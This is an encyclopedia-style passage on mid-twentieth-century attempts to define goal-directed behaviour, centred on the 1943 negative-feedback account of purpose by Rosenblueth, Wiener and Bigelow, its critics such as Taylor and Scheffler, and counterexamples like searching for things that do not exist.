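# Mid-twentieth-century definitions of goal-directedness and their counterexamples

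## Why a definition of goal-directedness was wanted

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour for the sake of some outcome, called the goal-state, whether or not anyone intends that outcome. A salmon swims upstream to reach the water where it hatched, and a runner's body sweats to stay near its normal temperature. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* begins with a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which has a goal, and a pendulum returning to rest, which has none. Most people can sort such examples without a theory, but explaining the difference is harder. Between 1943 and the late 1970s, philosophers, biologists and the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines) tried to explain it without mentioning minds. The best-known attempt, a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, identified purpose with control by negative feedback.

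### The problem of final causes

We normally explain an event by something that happened earlier, as when we say that an apple fell because somebody had shaken the tree. Explanations by goals seem to cite something later. If a salmon leaps at a waterfall in order to reach its natal stream, the arrival that explains the leap is still days away, and may never happen if the fish dies on the rocks. Philosophers call an outcome that explains in this way a final cause, and the explanation teleological, from the Greek *telos*, "end". Garson's *Function and Teleology* (2008) uses the usual name for the difficulty, backwards causation, because teleological explanations seem to break the rule that later events cannot help to cause earlier ones. Many readers think that Aristotle, the classical defender of final causes, believed in a separate kind of causation. Garson also offers a milder reading, in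 which Aristotle was describing what a good explanation has to mention and made no claim that the future influences the past.

For deliberate human action, the puzzle has an easy answer. A woman who exercises for her health already has a thought of that health, and this thought, together with her other beliefs and desires, causes her to exercise, so the cause still comes before the effect. Thomas Aquinas applied the same answer to nature. He argued that natural bodies act for an end but have no intelligence, so some intelligence must direct them, as an archer directs an arrow. Kant, in one strand of his thinking, agreed that a purpose in nature would need a prior idea in some mind, but he denied that science could include such a mind in a causal explanation. He held that talk of natural purposes could only guide research.

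In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry argued that physical processes are not directed towards their later states merely because laws of motion fix those states as firmly as earlier ones. A falling body obeys *v = gt*, where *t* is the time that has already passed, so its speed at any moment depends on that history and would be the same if the fall stopped there. Some processes tend towards a final state that interests us, as a sliding body tends to come to rest, but that state does no more to determine the motion than any other state along the way. Perry held that an event occurs for the sake of a sequel only if it takes place because it has that sequel rather than some other.

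### The options around 1940

Anyone who wanted to explain purposive behaviour outside human deliberation had only unattractive options. One was vitalism, the doctrine that living things contain a special life-force. Some striking biological findings supported it. In the 1890s the experimenters Colucci and Wolff found that a newt can regrow a lost lens from the edge of the iris, tissue that plays no part in forming the lens in the embryo. A force that steers growth towards a lens would account for this, but only because vitalists had defined it as having that power. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later listed vitalism among the reasons why teleology remained controversial in biology, along with backwards causation, conflict with mechanistic explanation and the attribution of minds where there are none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Teleological Notions in Biology* adds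 a fifth complaint, that teleological claims cannot be tested.

The philosopher C. J. Ducasse defended the appeal to minds in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926). He held that an act is purposive only if the agent believes the act will bring about some result, desires that result, and acts because of that belief and desire together. His definition was compatible with mechanism, since it allowed that belief and desire might be nerve currents. But it excluded much that looks purposive. When somebody draws water from a tank with a ball float, the falling ball opens the intake pipe and the tank refills. Ducasse saw only mechanics in this, and thought people call the restored level an "end result" because they take an interest in it themselves. By his definition, a prospector digging for gold acts on purpose, but a squirrel storing nuts does not, since nobody supposes it believes the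 nuts will save it from starving next winter. Anyone who thinks the squirrel's hoarding is nevertheless *for* something needs another account.

The remaining option was to stop talking about purpose. The psychologist William McDougall, who thought this a mistake, wrote in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* that only "the crude behaviourists" still ignored purposive activity completely. Dropping the word avoids the puzzle, but it also leaves the woodpecker and the pendulum undistinguished, even though they behave differently.

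### Purpose in behaviour before cybernetics

The difference may instead lie in the behaviour itself, an idea Perry had already worked out in some detail. He described "complementary adjustment", in which an organism's response varies with what the environment does to it so that the two together give a constant result. He wrote this as *E + R = C*, where *E* is the environment's action, *R* the response and *C* the constant. In the simplest case the constant is zero and the response cancels the disturbance, as when faster breathing removes excess carbon dioxide. In growth, or in the search for food, each response combines with circumstances to produce the next step in an orderly series. Perry illustrated this with sums that climb towards ten: 1 + 1 = 2, 3 + 0 = 3, 5 − 1 = 4, 2 + 3 = 5. The organism's contribution at each step depends on what the environment has supplied. He added a preparatory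 kind of adjustment for cases such as migration, where the bird's whole journey offsets the whole coming of winter and the cold never reaches it.

Perry saw that some machines also counteract disturbances. The governor of a steam engine holds its speed steady, and when a house cools, a thermostat turns on the furnace, which warms the house while the cold wind is still blowing. Perry thought it irrelevant to how the thermostat operates that human beings designed it. A candle flame, by contrast, regains its shape after a gust only because the gust has stopped, and a whirlpool also does nothing to resist a disturbance.

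By 1917 he had the examples that cybernetics later made famous, but he declined to call them purposive. He allowed that one could sensibly call the thermostat's set temperature "good". But he argued that the response occurs because of the stimulus, under a fixed rule that links the two, and that the result, though constant, plays no part in causing the response. In the stricter sense he preferred, behaviour is purposive only if it occurs when it leads to a certain result and does not occur otherwise. He therefore reserved the word for adjustment that can be modified. Anyone who counts the thermostat as goal-directed has to explain why this requirement is too strict.

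Four years later Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), did offer a behavioural definition of purpose. A hungry animal is restless, goes where food is often found, eats, and then quietens down. Russell called this a behaviour-cycle, which he defined as a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet. Russell argued that a prior impulse, not the future result, drives each act, because a bird building its first nest cannot foresee the chicks. He knew that the boundary of his definition was vague, since rivers also keep moving until they reach the sea, and an animal that falls off a cliff struggles until it hits the ground and then lies still. He excluded the fall by ruling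 out movements that ordinary physical forces would also produce in a dead body.

The marine biologist E. S. Russell (no relation of the argument so far, despite the name) came to the subject from experiments on animals and plants. His list of the marks of directive activity dates from 1945, two years after the feedback paper, but it rests on older biology. In the chapter reprinted as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* he gave five:

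1. Action stops when the organism reaches the goal.
2. If the organism does not reach the goal, action usually persists.
3. The action may vary: other methods may replace one that fails, or make up for one that falls short.
4. The organism may reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

E. S. Russell thought that a rolling stone is not goal-directed because, when something blocks its path, it neither persists nor switches to other means. Animals can do both. A flicker, an American woodpecker that normally lays between five and nine eggs, laid 71 in 73 days because a collector kept removing them, and a dung beetle without its hind legs pushes its ball with its middle legs and the stumps. Stopping at an end state does not distinguish animals from stones. A beetle on its back stops struggling once it is upright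 or has been given something to cling to, but a rolling stone also comes to a stop, and an inorganic system may even reach the same equilibrium from different starting points.

His marks describe organisms well but fall short of a definition. He said that they hold "normally, though not invariably", and he used the word "goal" in stating them. Observation cannot establish the fifth, because an observer who finds no determining condition may have missed it. He thought that neither mechanism nor conscious purpose could explain directiveness, and he regarded it as a basic feature of life, which excluded machines.

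### Four demands on a definition

What the later writers wanted can be put as four demands, each of which answers a fault in one of these earlier accounts.

1. **It should cover people, animals, organs and machines.** Gerd Sommerhoff, who published a mathematical treatment in 1950, sought a single account for human agents, for living systems without intentions and for inanimate systems. The philosopher Ernest Nagel endorsed that aim.
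2. **It should use no word for purpose.** "Goal", "end", "intention" and their equivalents may not appear among the defining terms, or the definition goes in a circle.
3. **It should need no backward causation.** Everything that produces the behaviour must exist before or during it.
4. **Observation should be able to test it.** Somebody who watches the system, or experiments on it, should be able to find out whether it has a goal.

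The second demand is easy to break by accident. Mayr defined a goal-directed process as one under the control of a program, and a program as coded information that leads a process "toward a given end". Garson notes that this definition is still teleological because it uses the word "end".

The fourth demand is open to challenge. How people find out that something has a goal is a different question from what makes it true that it has one. Samir Okasha makes this point in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) against Nagel, who had objected to Mayr that nobody observes the program when judging that a process is goal-directed. Mayr could reply that the program makes the process goal-directed, however people come to judge that it is. Still, most of the definitions between 1943 and the 1970s conform to the demand, which explains why they are stated in terms of behaviour, or of what a system would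 do if disturbed.

### Goals and functions

A definition of goals also has to exclude related concepts, the closest of which is function. Antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything. Only behaviour and processes can have goals. Even when something can have both a goal and a function, the two may differ.

Larry Wright argued for this in 1973 with the example of freshwater plankton, small drifting organisms that change their depth over the course of the day. The goal of the movement, according to Wright, is to keep the light around them roughly constant, as experiments with artificial light can establish. Its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. (Wright had his own definition of goal-directedness, which looks to the past effects of behaviour.)

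Okasha corrects the biology. Light is indeed the main cue, but oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit; the leading hypothesis is that the plankton avoid predators. In *Vertical Migration of Zooplankton as an Evolutionarily Stable Strategy*, Gabriel and Thomas (1988) described animals that stay near the surface only at night and swim far down around sunrise, and reported continuing debate about why they do it. Wright's distinction still holds after the correction. On the standard account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, and selection can favour a behaviour that tracks light because of something else that is correlated with light.

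Okasha accepts only part of Wright's claim, however. Wright thought that a behaviour's function could also be a later consequence of its goal. But if a behaviour leads to a goal-state that then leads to some benefit, reaching the goal-state also contributes to survival and may as well be called the function. Function and goal are clearly distinct only when the benefit accompanies the goal-state without following from it. Such cases are enough to show that one cannot simply treat a behaviour's function as its goal, even though evolutionary biology can explain functions without appealing to future causes.

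### Conditions and counterexamples

The definitions in this debate are meant to give necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness. A condition is necessary if nothing is goal-directed without meeting it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is goal-directed. Being a parent, for example, is necessary for being a mother but not sufficient, since fathers are parents too. A definition therefore fails if it includes even one thing that is not goal-directed or excludes even one thing that is.

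Bertrand Russell, for example, defined what someone wants as whatever ends their behaviour-cycle. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected by imagining that he wanted an apple and lost his appetite because somebody punched him in the stomach. The punch ended the cycle, so by Russell's definition it was what he had wanted. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, finds the objection very powerful and adds a case adapted from one of Russell's examples. A man out looking for his dog falls into a coal-cellar, which ends the search, but nobody would conclude that he was looking for the cellar. In both cases the definition's conditions are met, but it identifies the wrong goal. Russell himself had noticed that there can also be desire without any behaviour-cycle, since people have idle wishes that lead to no activity.

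The natural repair is to say that the purpose is whatever result *tends* to end cycles of that kind. A punch would then not count as the purpose of a search for apples, because such searches seldom end with one. But Griffin points out that one must know that the behaviour is apple-seeking before one can ask how apple-seeking usually ends. Unless Russell can sort the cycles into kinds in some other way, the repaired definition presupposes the purpose it was meant to supply.

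A defender of a definition can also reject the verdict on a counterexample. The method treats clear cases as data, as a scientist treats measurements, and Okasha observes that Mayr and Nagel both thought they knew, a few problem cases aside, which processes are goal-directed. He doubts that they were entitled to think so. Embryonic development, the regulation of body temperature, migration and the writing of an article work in quite different ways, and they may have in common only that they remind people of someone aiming at something. The doubt has less force against Wittgenstein's apple, since hardly anyone would accept that he wanted the punch. It has much more force against Ducasse's water tank, which Ducasse took to show that restoring a level is not enough for purpose, because a writer who wants the definition to cover machines can count the same tank as a success.

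## Purpose as control by negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classified the behaviour of animals and machines under the same headings and counted machines that correct their own errors as purposive. It reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance between the present state and the goal determines what the animal or machine does next. Perry had declined in 1917 to call thermostats and steam governors purposive, although he knew that they counteract disturbances.

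### The wartime problem

Early in the Second World War, an anti-aircraft shell could take 20 seconds to reach the right height, and its target might fly two miles in that time (Malapi-Nelson, 2015, *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*). Gunners therefore had to aim where they expected the aircraft to be when the shell arrived. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a "predictor", a machine that would estimate this position from the aircraft's recorded positions. The predictor was not a success, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, credits the project with leading Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between an actual state and an intended one.

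Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist and friend of Wiener's, linked feedback control to living bodies. A controller that corrects errors sometimes overcorrects, then swings back and forth without settling. According to David W. Bates, when Rosenblueth's colleagues asked him whether human physiology had any similar disorder, he answered at once that certain injuries to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, make voluntary motion break down in the same way.

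Feedback devices were ancient. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of the subject, begins with a water clock that the mechanic Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC. He kept the water in the clock's vessel at a constant level in much the same way as the ball-float tank that Ducasse had considered purely mechanical. The new proposal in 1943 was that a single analysis could apply to such devices, animals and people.

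### From behaviour to prediction

Rosenblueth and colleagues started from what an observer can record from outside. An object's output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input is any outside event that modifies it. Behaviour is any change of the object with respect to its surroundings. The observer leaves aside how the object works inside, which belongs to a different kind of study that they called functional. Almost everything behaves in this sense, so they narrowed the term in five steps:

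1. Behaviour is active if the object itself is the source of the energy in its output. Otherwise it is passive, like the flight of a thrown object, or of a soaring bird, which controls energy that remains in the air.
2. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, and purposeless, or random, if not.
3. Purposeful behaviour is "feed-back" or "teleological" if signals from the goal modify it while it is going on.
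4. Feedback behaviour is predictive if it depends on an extrapolated future position. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, but a cat starting after a mouse runs towards a place the mouse has not yet reached.
5. Prediction has orders. The cat has to foresee only the path of the mouse. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of the target and the stone, which makes the prediction second-order, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires still higher orders.

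"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" acknowledges that its divisions are partly arbitrary. Behaviour could equally be divided into linear, where output is proportional to input, and non-linear. The paper justifies its own scheme on the grounds that it draws attention to purpose and prediction and applies to both organisms and machines.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a cat this is contact with the mouse, and for a torpedo it is collision with a ship. The definition suits pursuit better than regulation. When a runner's body sweats to stay near its normal temperature, it has no second object to reach and no final moment at which it has finished. Body temperature fits more easily with the general wording near the end of the paper, which refers to the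 difference between the object's state at any time and the final state "interpreted as the purpose".

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives three examples of machines that the second step should exclude. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock has a purpose for its designer and moves in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed at any specific final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but it can also be fired at random, so the paper holds that reaching a goal is not "intrinsic" to the gun's performance. By contrast, the paper considers a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful, and it uses the word "servomechanism" for machines of that kind.

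The word "intrinsic" is awkward for observers who have agreed to ignore the inside of the machine. They must distinguish the torpedo from the gun by behaviour alone, and they can, because the torpedo turns when its target moves and a bullet does not. But this test detects feedback, which belongs to the third step of the classification. For purpose in general, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" offers only the phrase "may be interpreted", and it concedes that such a vague definition is "operationally largely meaningless".

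"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" keeps the concept of purpose because of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to drink, and does not command particular muscles to contract in a particular order. The paper suggests that experimenters had failed to explain voluntary movement because electrical stimulation of the motor cortex sets off the output pathways without setting off a purpose. It therefore treats the purpose of a voluntary act as a physiological fact rather than a matter of interpretation. This may be true of people, but the argument is based on our awareness of our own voluntary activity, so it does not help an observer decide whether a torpedo or an amoeba has a purpose.

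The first step in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also excludes the soaring bird, even if it is soaring towards food, because only active behaviour can be purposeful. The paper does not discuss this problem. One could reply that the bird's muscles set the angle of its wings, and that these small active movements steer the much larger energy of the wind. That reply is sensible, but it makes control the criterion instead of the source of the energy.

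The fourth and fifth steps depend on what information an object can take in and use. To predict, an object must register time and at least one direction in space. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell informs it only about distance. A machine that anticipates the path of a moving lamp needs a photoelectric cell and a structure that can interpret the cell's signals. The paper suggests that rats and dogs probably cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this limit may help explain the gap between human beings and other mammals. It cites no experiment for either conjecture.

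### How the remaining error controls behaviour

Engineers used the word "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a device's output energy returns to it as input. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives the example of an electrical amplifier in which the returning signal has the same sign as the original and adds to it. This is positive feedback, which also causes the howl when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker. In the narrower sense, which the paper adopts, the remaining error relative to "a relatively specific goal" controls an object's behaviour. This feedback is negative because the signals restrain output that would otherwise carry the object past the goal.

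The output fed back into an amplifier can also have a negative sign. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes how Harold Black of Bell Laboratories found a way in 1927 to stabilize the amplifiers in undersea telephone cables. He gave them far more amplification than they needed and used negative feedback to cancel most of it. The remaining amplification stayed nearly constant as the vacuum tubes aged on the ocean floor.

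A small calculation shows what control by error involves. Suppose that a machine stands 8 metres short of its goal, and that at every step it corrects a fixed fraction *k* of the distance that remains. If *eₙ* is the error after *n* steps, then

*eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − keₙ = (1 − k)eₙ*

and after *n* steps the error is 8 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ. Everything depends on the size of *k*:

| *k* | Error at successive steps | Movement |
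|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 | away from the goal |
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | steadily closer |
| 1 | 8, 0 | arrives in one step |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | overshoots by less each time |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | swings for ever |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | overshoots by more each time |

A minus sign in the second column means that the machine has gone past the goal. The error shrinks only if *k* lies between 0 and 2. At *k* = 2.5 every correction is in the right direction but much too large, so the machine never reaches the goal. Apart from the alternating signs, its errors are the same as at *k* = −0.5, where the feedback is positive and drives the machine away from it. Rosenblueth and colleagues were describing this kind of failure when they wrote that badly damped feedback becomes "positive instead of negative" for certain frequencies of oscillation.

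A correction of exactly the right size can fail to remove an error if it is delayed. With *k* = 1 and no delay, one correction removes the whole error. Suppose instead that each correction responds to the error one step earlier. If the first two errors are 8 and 8, the next ones are 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Real devices are more complicated than either case. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the book that made the field widely known, Wiener worked with simple linear feedbacks. In the preface to the 1961 edition, he remarked that these had turned out to be far less simple, and far less linear, than they first looked.

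"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes a machine that chases a moving light. If the machine turns too far when the light moves, it receives a stronger stimulus from the other side and turns back, again too far, and the swings grow until it misses the light. The paper compares this machine with a patient whose cerebellum is diseased. The patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. From this likeness, the paper suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

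The comparison gives some reason to think that reaching for a glass depends on feedback, since a fault in feedback would produce just this pattern. It does not show that having a purpose consists in feedback. If anything, the patient's case suggests that a person can have a purpose without negative feedback, because he is still trying to drink while his corrections make matters worse. Someone who equated purpose with feedback that is actually negative would have to say that his purpose lapses as the swings grow. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" instead says that his purpose "will not be fulfilled", which assumes that he still has one.

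Feedback removes the need for backward causation. At every step in the table, the machine responds to an error that exists at that step, and its response changes the error it responds to next. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes this as present causes with present effects, arranged in a circle. Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that teleology had been discredited chiefly because people defined it to imply a cause later than its effect, and that when scientists dropped that idea, they also dropped the useful concept of purpose. They declined to discuss causality any further, and held that a teleological system can be as deterministic as any other.

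### Purposeful behaviour without feedback

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines negative feedback and then states that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require" it. A few lines later, the paper describes purposeful behaviour without it. A snake strikes at a frog, or a frog at a fly, so fast that a nerve impulse could hardly travel from the retina to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change the movement. This evidence concerns nerves, which the paper's method was supposed to leave aside, but an experimenter could check it from outside by moving the frog while the snake is striking. The other example is a machine set to run into a luminous object although it is insensitive to light.

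"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" claims that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, because an object needs some signals from the goal at some time to reach it. This reason is weaker than the claim. A snake striking at a frog meets the requirement, since it has to detect the frog before it strikes. But a signal that arrives before the strike can only aim it. Feedback in the narrow sense is control by the error that remains once the behavior is under way, and the earlier signal carries no information about that error.

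The machine that cannot detect light does not satisfy even the weaker requirement. It never receives a signal from the lamp, and hits the lamp only because somebody pointed it the right way. It therefore seems no different from the gun, which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" excludes on the previous page. A person can aim either one at a target or point it at random. If random shooting shows that hitting a target is not intrinsic to the gun, the same argument should exclude the machine.

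The general claim covers more cases if it is applied to longer stretches of behaviour, but then whether something is purposeful depends on where the observer decides that the behaviour begins and ends. A snake that misses a frog may strike again, aiming at where the frog is now, so the hunt involves feedback even if no single strike does. Similarly, gunners cannot steer an anti-aircraft shell once it has left the gun, but if they see it burst behind the aircraft, they can aim further ahead next time. Looking at longer stretches still leaves out the snake that catches the frog at the first attempt. That snake might have struck again after a miss, but the 1943 definition refers only to signals that do modify the behaviour, not to what would have happened otherwise.

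The paper therefore permits two readings. If negative feedback is necessary for purpose, the single successful strike is a counterexample. If it is not, feedback defines only the narrower class that the paper calls teleological, and the definition of purpose in general still rests on the phrase "may be interpreted". The closing pages favour the second reading, since they make *teleological* behaviour "synonymous with behavior controlled by negative feed-back". Many readers have nevertheless taken feedback to be the paper's criterion of purposive behaviour in general, including the Hungarian philosopher Edit Rózsahegyi (1969) in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* ("On the Philosophical Content of the Cybernetic Concept of 'Internal Goal'").

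### The exchange of 1950

By 1950 *Cybernetics* had drawn attention to the earlier paper. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Richard Taylor (1950) examined that paper closely and criticized most of its definitions. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, Taylor answered them, and all three pieces appeared in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*.

Taylor's main objection was that the definitions are far too broad. If behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a motionless object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the paper uses once and never explains. Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, almost any process that ends has reached a goal, because whatever stops does so in some definite position relative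 to other things.

The 1943 paper excluded clocks because their movement has no specific final condition, but a clock that breaks down does end in one. Rózsahegyi imagines a wall clock that has stopped at eleven and asks whether the position of its hands was the goal of its running. She answers that it obviously was not, since that position plays no part in explaining how the clock ran before. Nobody would dispute this, but it depends on the movement not having been directed *to* that position, and the paper's definition left "directed to" unexplained.

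Taylor also attacked the paper's best example. In Malapi-Nelson's account, he imagined a ship pulling a torpedo towards itself by a wire fixed to the torpedo's nose. The wire corrects disturbances to the torpedo's course, and the torpedo eventually hits the ship, yet nobody would say that it is seeking the ship.

The 1943 classification excludes Taylor's torpedo because the ship supplies the energy, which makes the torpedo's behaviour passive. The same rule would exclude a compass needle that swings back to north after a knock, because the energy comes from the knock and the earth's magnetic field. But the rule also excludes the soaring bird, and a small change to Taylor's example avoids it. If the torpedo has a motor and drives itself along a taut wire to the ship, its behaviour is active, it ends in a definite correlation with the ship, and the wire pushes it back whenever it strays. To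 deny that it is goal-directed, one would have to say that the wire exerts a force on the torpedo without giving it a signal about its error. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" often refers to signals but never explains what distinguishes a signal from any other influence.

Malapi-Nelson thinks the strongest point in the reply was that Taylor still relied on a Newtonian picture of causes, whereas causes in complex systems act in non-linear ways. Rosenblueth and Wiener also dismissed some of his objections as merely verbal. Neither response does much to answer the wire example. The 1943 definitions do not require non-linearity, and the machine in the table above corrects its errors although it is entirely linear. The question of what "correlation" means is also more than verbal, because the definition of a goal depends on it.

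Their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down is a better argument. In the passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a human driver. An observer who saw each car turn whenever the man turned could describe both in the same terms. This is a good reason to want one account of purpose for people and machines, but it does not show that their account was enough, because they assume from the start that the car has the "clear purpose" of running the man down. The human driver also knows what he is trying to do without watching where the car goes, a point Taylor made about agents in general in his final contribution.

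### Designers' intentions and the choice of goal

In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener rejected the argument that a torpedo's purpose may really be its engineers', since it has a goal only because they gave it one. According to Rózsahegyi, they held that the designer's aims do not settle whether a machine is purposeful, because a servomechanism has an internal goal of its own. The goal of a torpedo that homes on sound is the source of the sound, that of a light-seeking device is the light, and that of a mechanical dog chasing a rabbit is the rabbit.

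Rózsahegyi agreed with them in part. A hunting rifle also serves human aims, she pointed out, but its target has no influence on how it works. If someone pulls the trigger by accident, the rifle fires the same way whether the bullet hits an animal or flies into the air. A homing torpedo's whole operation, by contrast, changes when a target appears. Both machines have designers, so the designers' aims cannot be what distinguishes them.

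She nevertheless thought that the machine's goal could not be explained without reference to human aims. She argued that the final state cannot guide the machine's movement because it does not yet exist while the machine is moving. It exists beforehand only as an idea in somebody's head, and that person gives the machine the structure that will bring the state about.

The designers' intentions explain how the torpedo came to have its structure. But a torpedo that homes on engine noise may turn towards a ship of its own side if that ship is louder than the enemy's. Its designers did not want this, so anyone predicting its course needs to know about the noise rather than their wishes. An account that located every machine's goal in its designer would also need a separate explanation of the cat's goals, because the cat has no designer on the ordinary scientific view.

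In his answer to Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, Taylor allowed that they had removed some of the difficulties. He accepted their complaint that he had criticized their conception of purpose without offering an alternative, and he proposed an analysis in terms of belief and desire, similar to Ducasse's. He also noted that Perry had discussed a nearly identical thesis more than thirty years earlier. But he still questioned how anyone identifies the goal of an inanimate process. Such a process leads to many states of affairs, and he suspected that people pick out one of them as the goal by tacitly bringing in human purposes.

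Negative feedback gives an observer a way to choose which state is the goal. Taylor himself had shown, in a note to his first paper, that one can define such feedback without the word "goal": the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object "to oppose whatever it is doing". If this opposition disappears at one state, an observer can call that state the goal, and can find it by displacing the object and seeing where the corrections stop. In the table, it is the point where the error is zero. The stopped clock has no such state, since nothing moves its hands back if somebody pushes them. This procedure answers much of the objection that the definition is too broad, and does so without relying on what the designer had in mind, but it means that the snake's single strike no longer counts as purposeful. It also fails to exclude the torpedo on its wire or a pendulum.

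The rabbit and the light, which Rosenblueth and Wiener listed as goals in their reply, are goal-objects, whereas the 1943 definition made the goal a final condition, such as contact with the rabbit. Their own remarks show that the object alone does not determine the goal, because they allowed that a device may have the "negative" goal of avoiding light. A light-seeker and a light-avoider can respond to the same lamp, but their goals differ in the relation to the lamp that each tends to bring about. Rózsahegyi concluded that the goal must be this relation. However, a relation that does not yet hold, such as a future collision, cannot send signals; only the lamp or the rabbit can. A definition that depends on signals from the goal therefore requires the goal-object to exist during the behaviour, but animals and people sometimes search for things that do not exist.

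## Goals whose object does not exist

The feedback definition of 1943 requires signals from the goal, but people and animals can seek things that cannot send them any. A person may search a carpet for a pin that is not there, and a cat may crouch for an hour in front of a hole that the mouse has left. In the later nineteenth century, astronomers looked for Vulcan, a planet that Urbain Le Verrier had predicted inside the orbit of Mercury, but no such planet exists.

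Perry had thought about the pin in 1918. He observed that the searcher is not after any particular pin, and can carry on perfectly well when there is none. He compared the pin to a hypothetical key, which would fit a certain lock if the key existed. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), traces the use of such cases against cybernetics to Taylor's second paper of 1950. Taylor was answering Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, who had complained that there was little, if anything, in their original paper to which he did not object. The philosopher Israel Scheffler developed the difficulty in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) and *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). It runs as follows:

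1. According to the feedback definition, behaviour has a goal only if signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on. The goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a correlation with some other object or event.
2. People and animals sometimes look for things that do not exist, or that are not where they are looking.
3. While they look, their behaviour has a goal.
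4. What does not exist sends no signals, and nothing can reach a correlation with it.
5. Therefore behaviour can have a goal without meeting the definition.

The conclusion is only that feedback of this kind is not necessary for having a goal, though it could still be sufficient. Someone who thinks the 1943 paper used feedback to define only the narrower class it called teleological can also accept the argument, and say that the cat's wait is purposeful but not teleological. But a cat at an empty hole may make exactly the same movements for an hour as a cat at an occupied one, and it would be odd to classify them differently because of something neither has yet detected.

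Premise 3 is hard to deny. If it were false, a person who learned that there had never been a pin would have to conclude that they had not been looking for one.

Premise 4 is more open to challenge. Contact with a mouse can be described even if it never happens, so the definition could refer to the correlation that *would* complete the hunt, much as Perry's key would fit the lock. This does not work for signals, because a signal that would have arrived if there had been a mouse cannot affect what the cat does now. A defender could point to other signals, such as the smell of mouse in the hole or the difference between Mercury's orbit and what astronomers calculated from Newton's theory. These signals did guide the search, but the smell comes from an empty hole, and the irregularity in Mercury's orbit has nothing to do with Vulcan. To count them as signals "from the goal", the defender has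 to explain, for example, what connects the smell to an absent mouse.

### Goals that need no object

The difficulty does not affect every goal. When a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a room at 15, the room at 20 degrees does not exist yet, and if the furnace is broken it never will. The thermostat responds to the air around it now, so it needs no signal from that future room, and the error is 5 degrees whether or not the room ever warms up. A thermostat has a goal-state but no goal-object, and the same is true of a body that regulates its temperature or the water in its blood.

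The 1943 definition of a goal suits pursuit better than regulation, but its feedback requirement suits regulation better, because the air can always be sensed and the mouse may not be.

One response is to redescribe pursuit as regulation. On this view, a hungry animal is directed at the state of being fed rather than at any food outside it. *Emotion Regulation and Goal-Directedness* (Wajnerman Paz, 2018) describes some of the chemistry. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin in proportion to the body's energy stores, and leptin quiets brain cells that stimulate feeding. When the stores run down, leptin falls and the animal looks for food. A rat would do this even in a barn with no food, because a shortage inside the rat drives the search.

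Low leptin explains why the rat keeps searching, but it explains much less about what the rat is searching for, since leptin is equally low whether the rat is digging for roots or climbing towards a sack of grain. And no known hormone runs short in a person who has lost a pin, or in an astronomer who has not found a planet. Redescribing their goals as states would require mentioning the object again, as in "the state of having found a pin", and something must still make the search aim at that state.

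### Comparison with an inner standard

A better repair starts from the thermostat, which needs no signal from its goal because its setting already specifies the goal. Perhaps the pin-hunter and the cat also have a specification of what they are after and compare the world with it. Tugby attributes proposals of this kind to Edward Manier (1971), Frederick Adams (1979) and Roger Faber (1986), who required a goal-directed system to contain a representation of its goal. In Adams's version, the system receives its feedback from the representation of the target instead of from the target itself.

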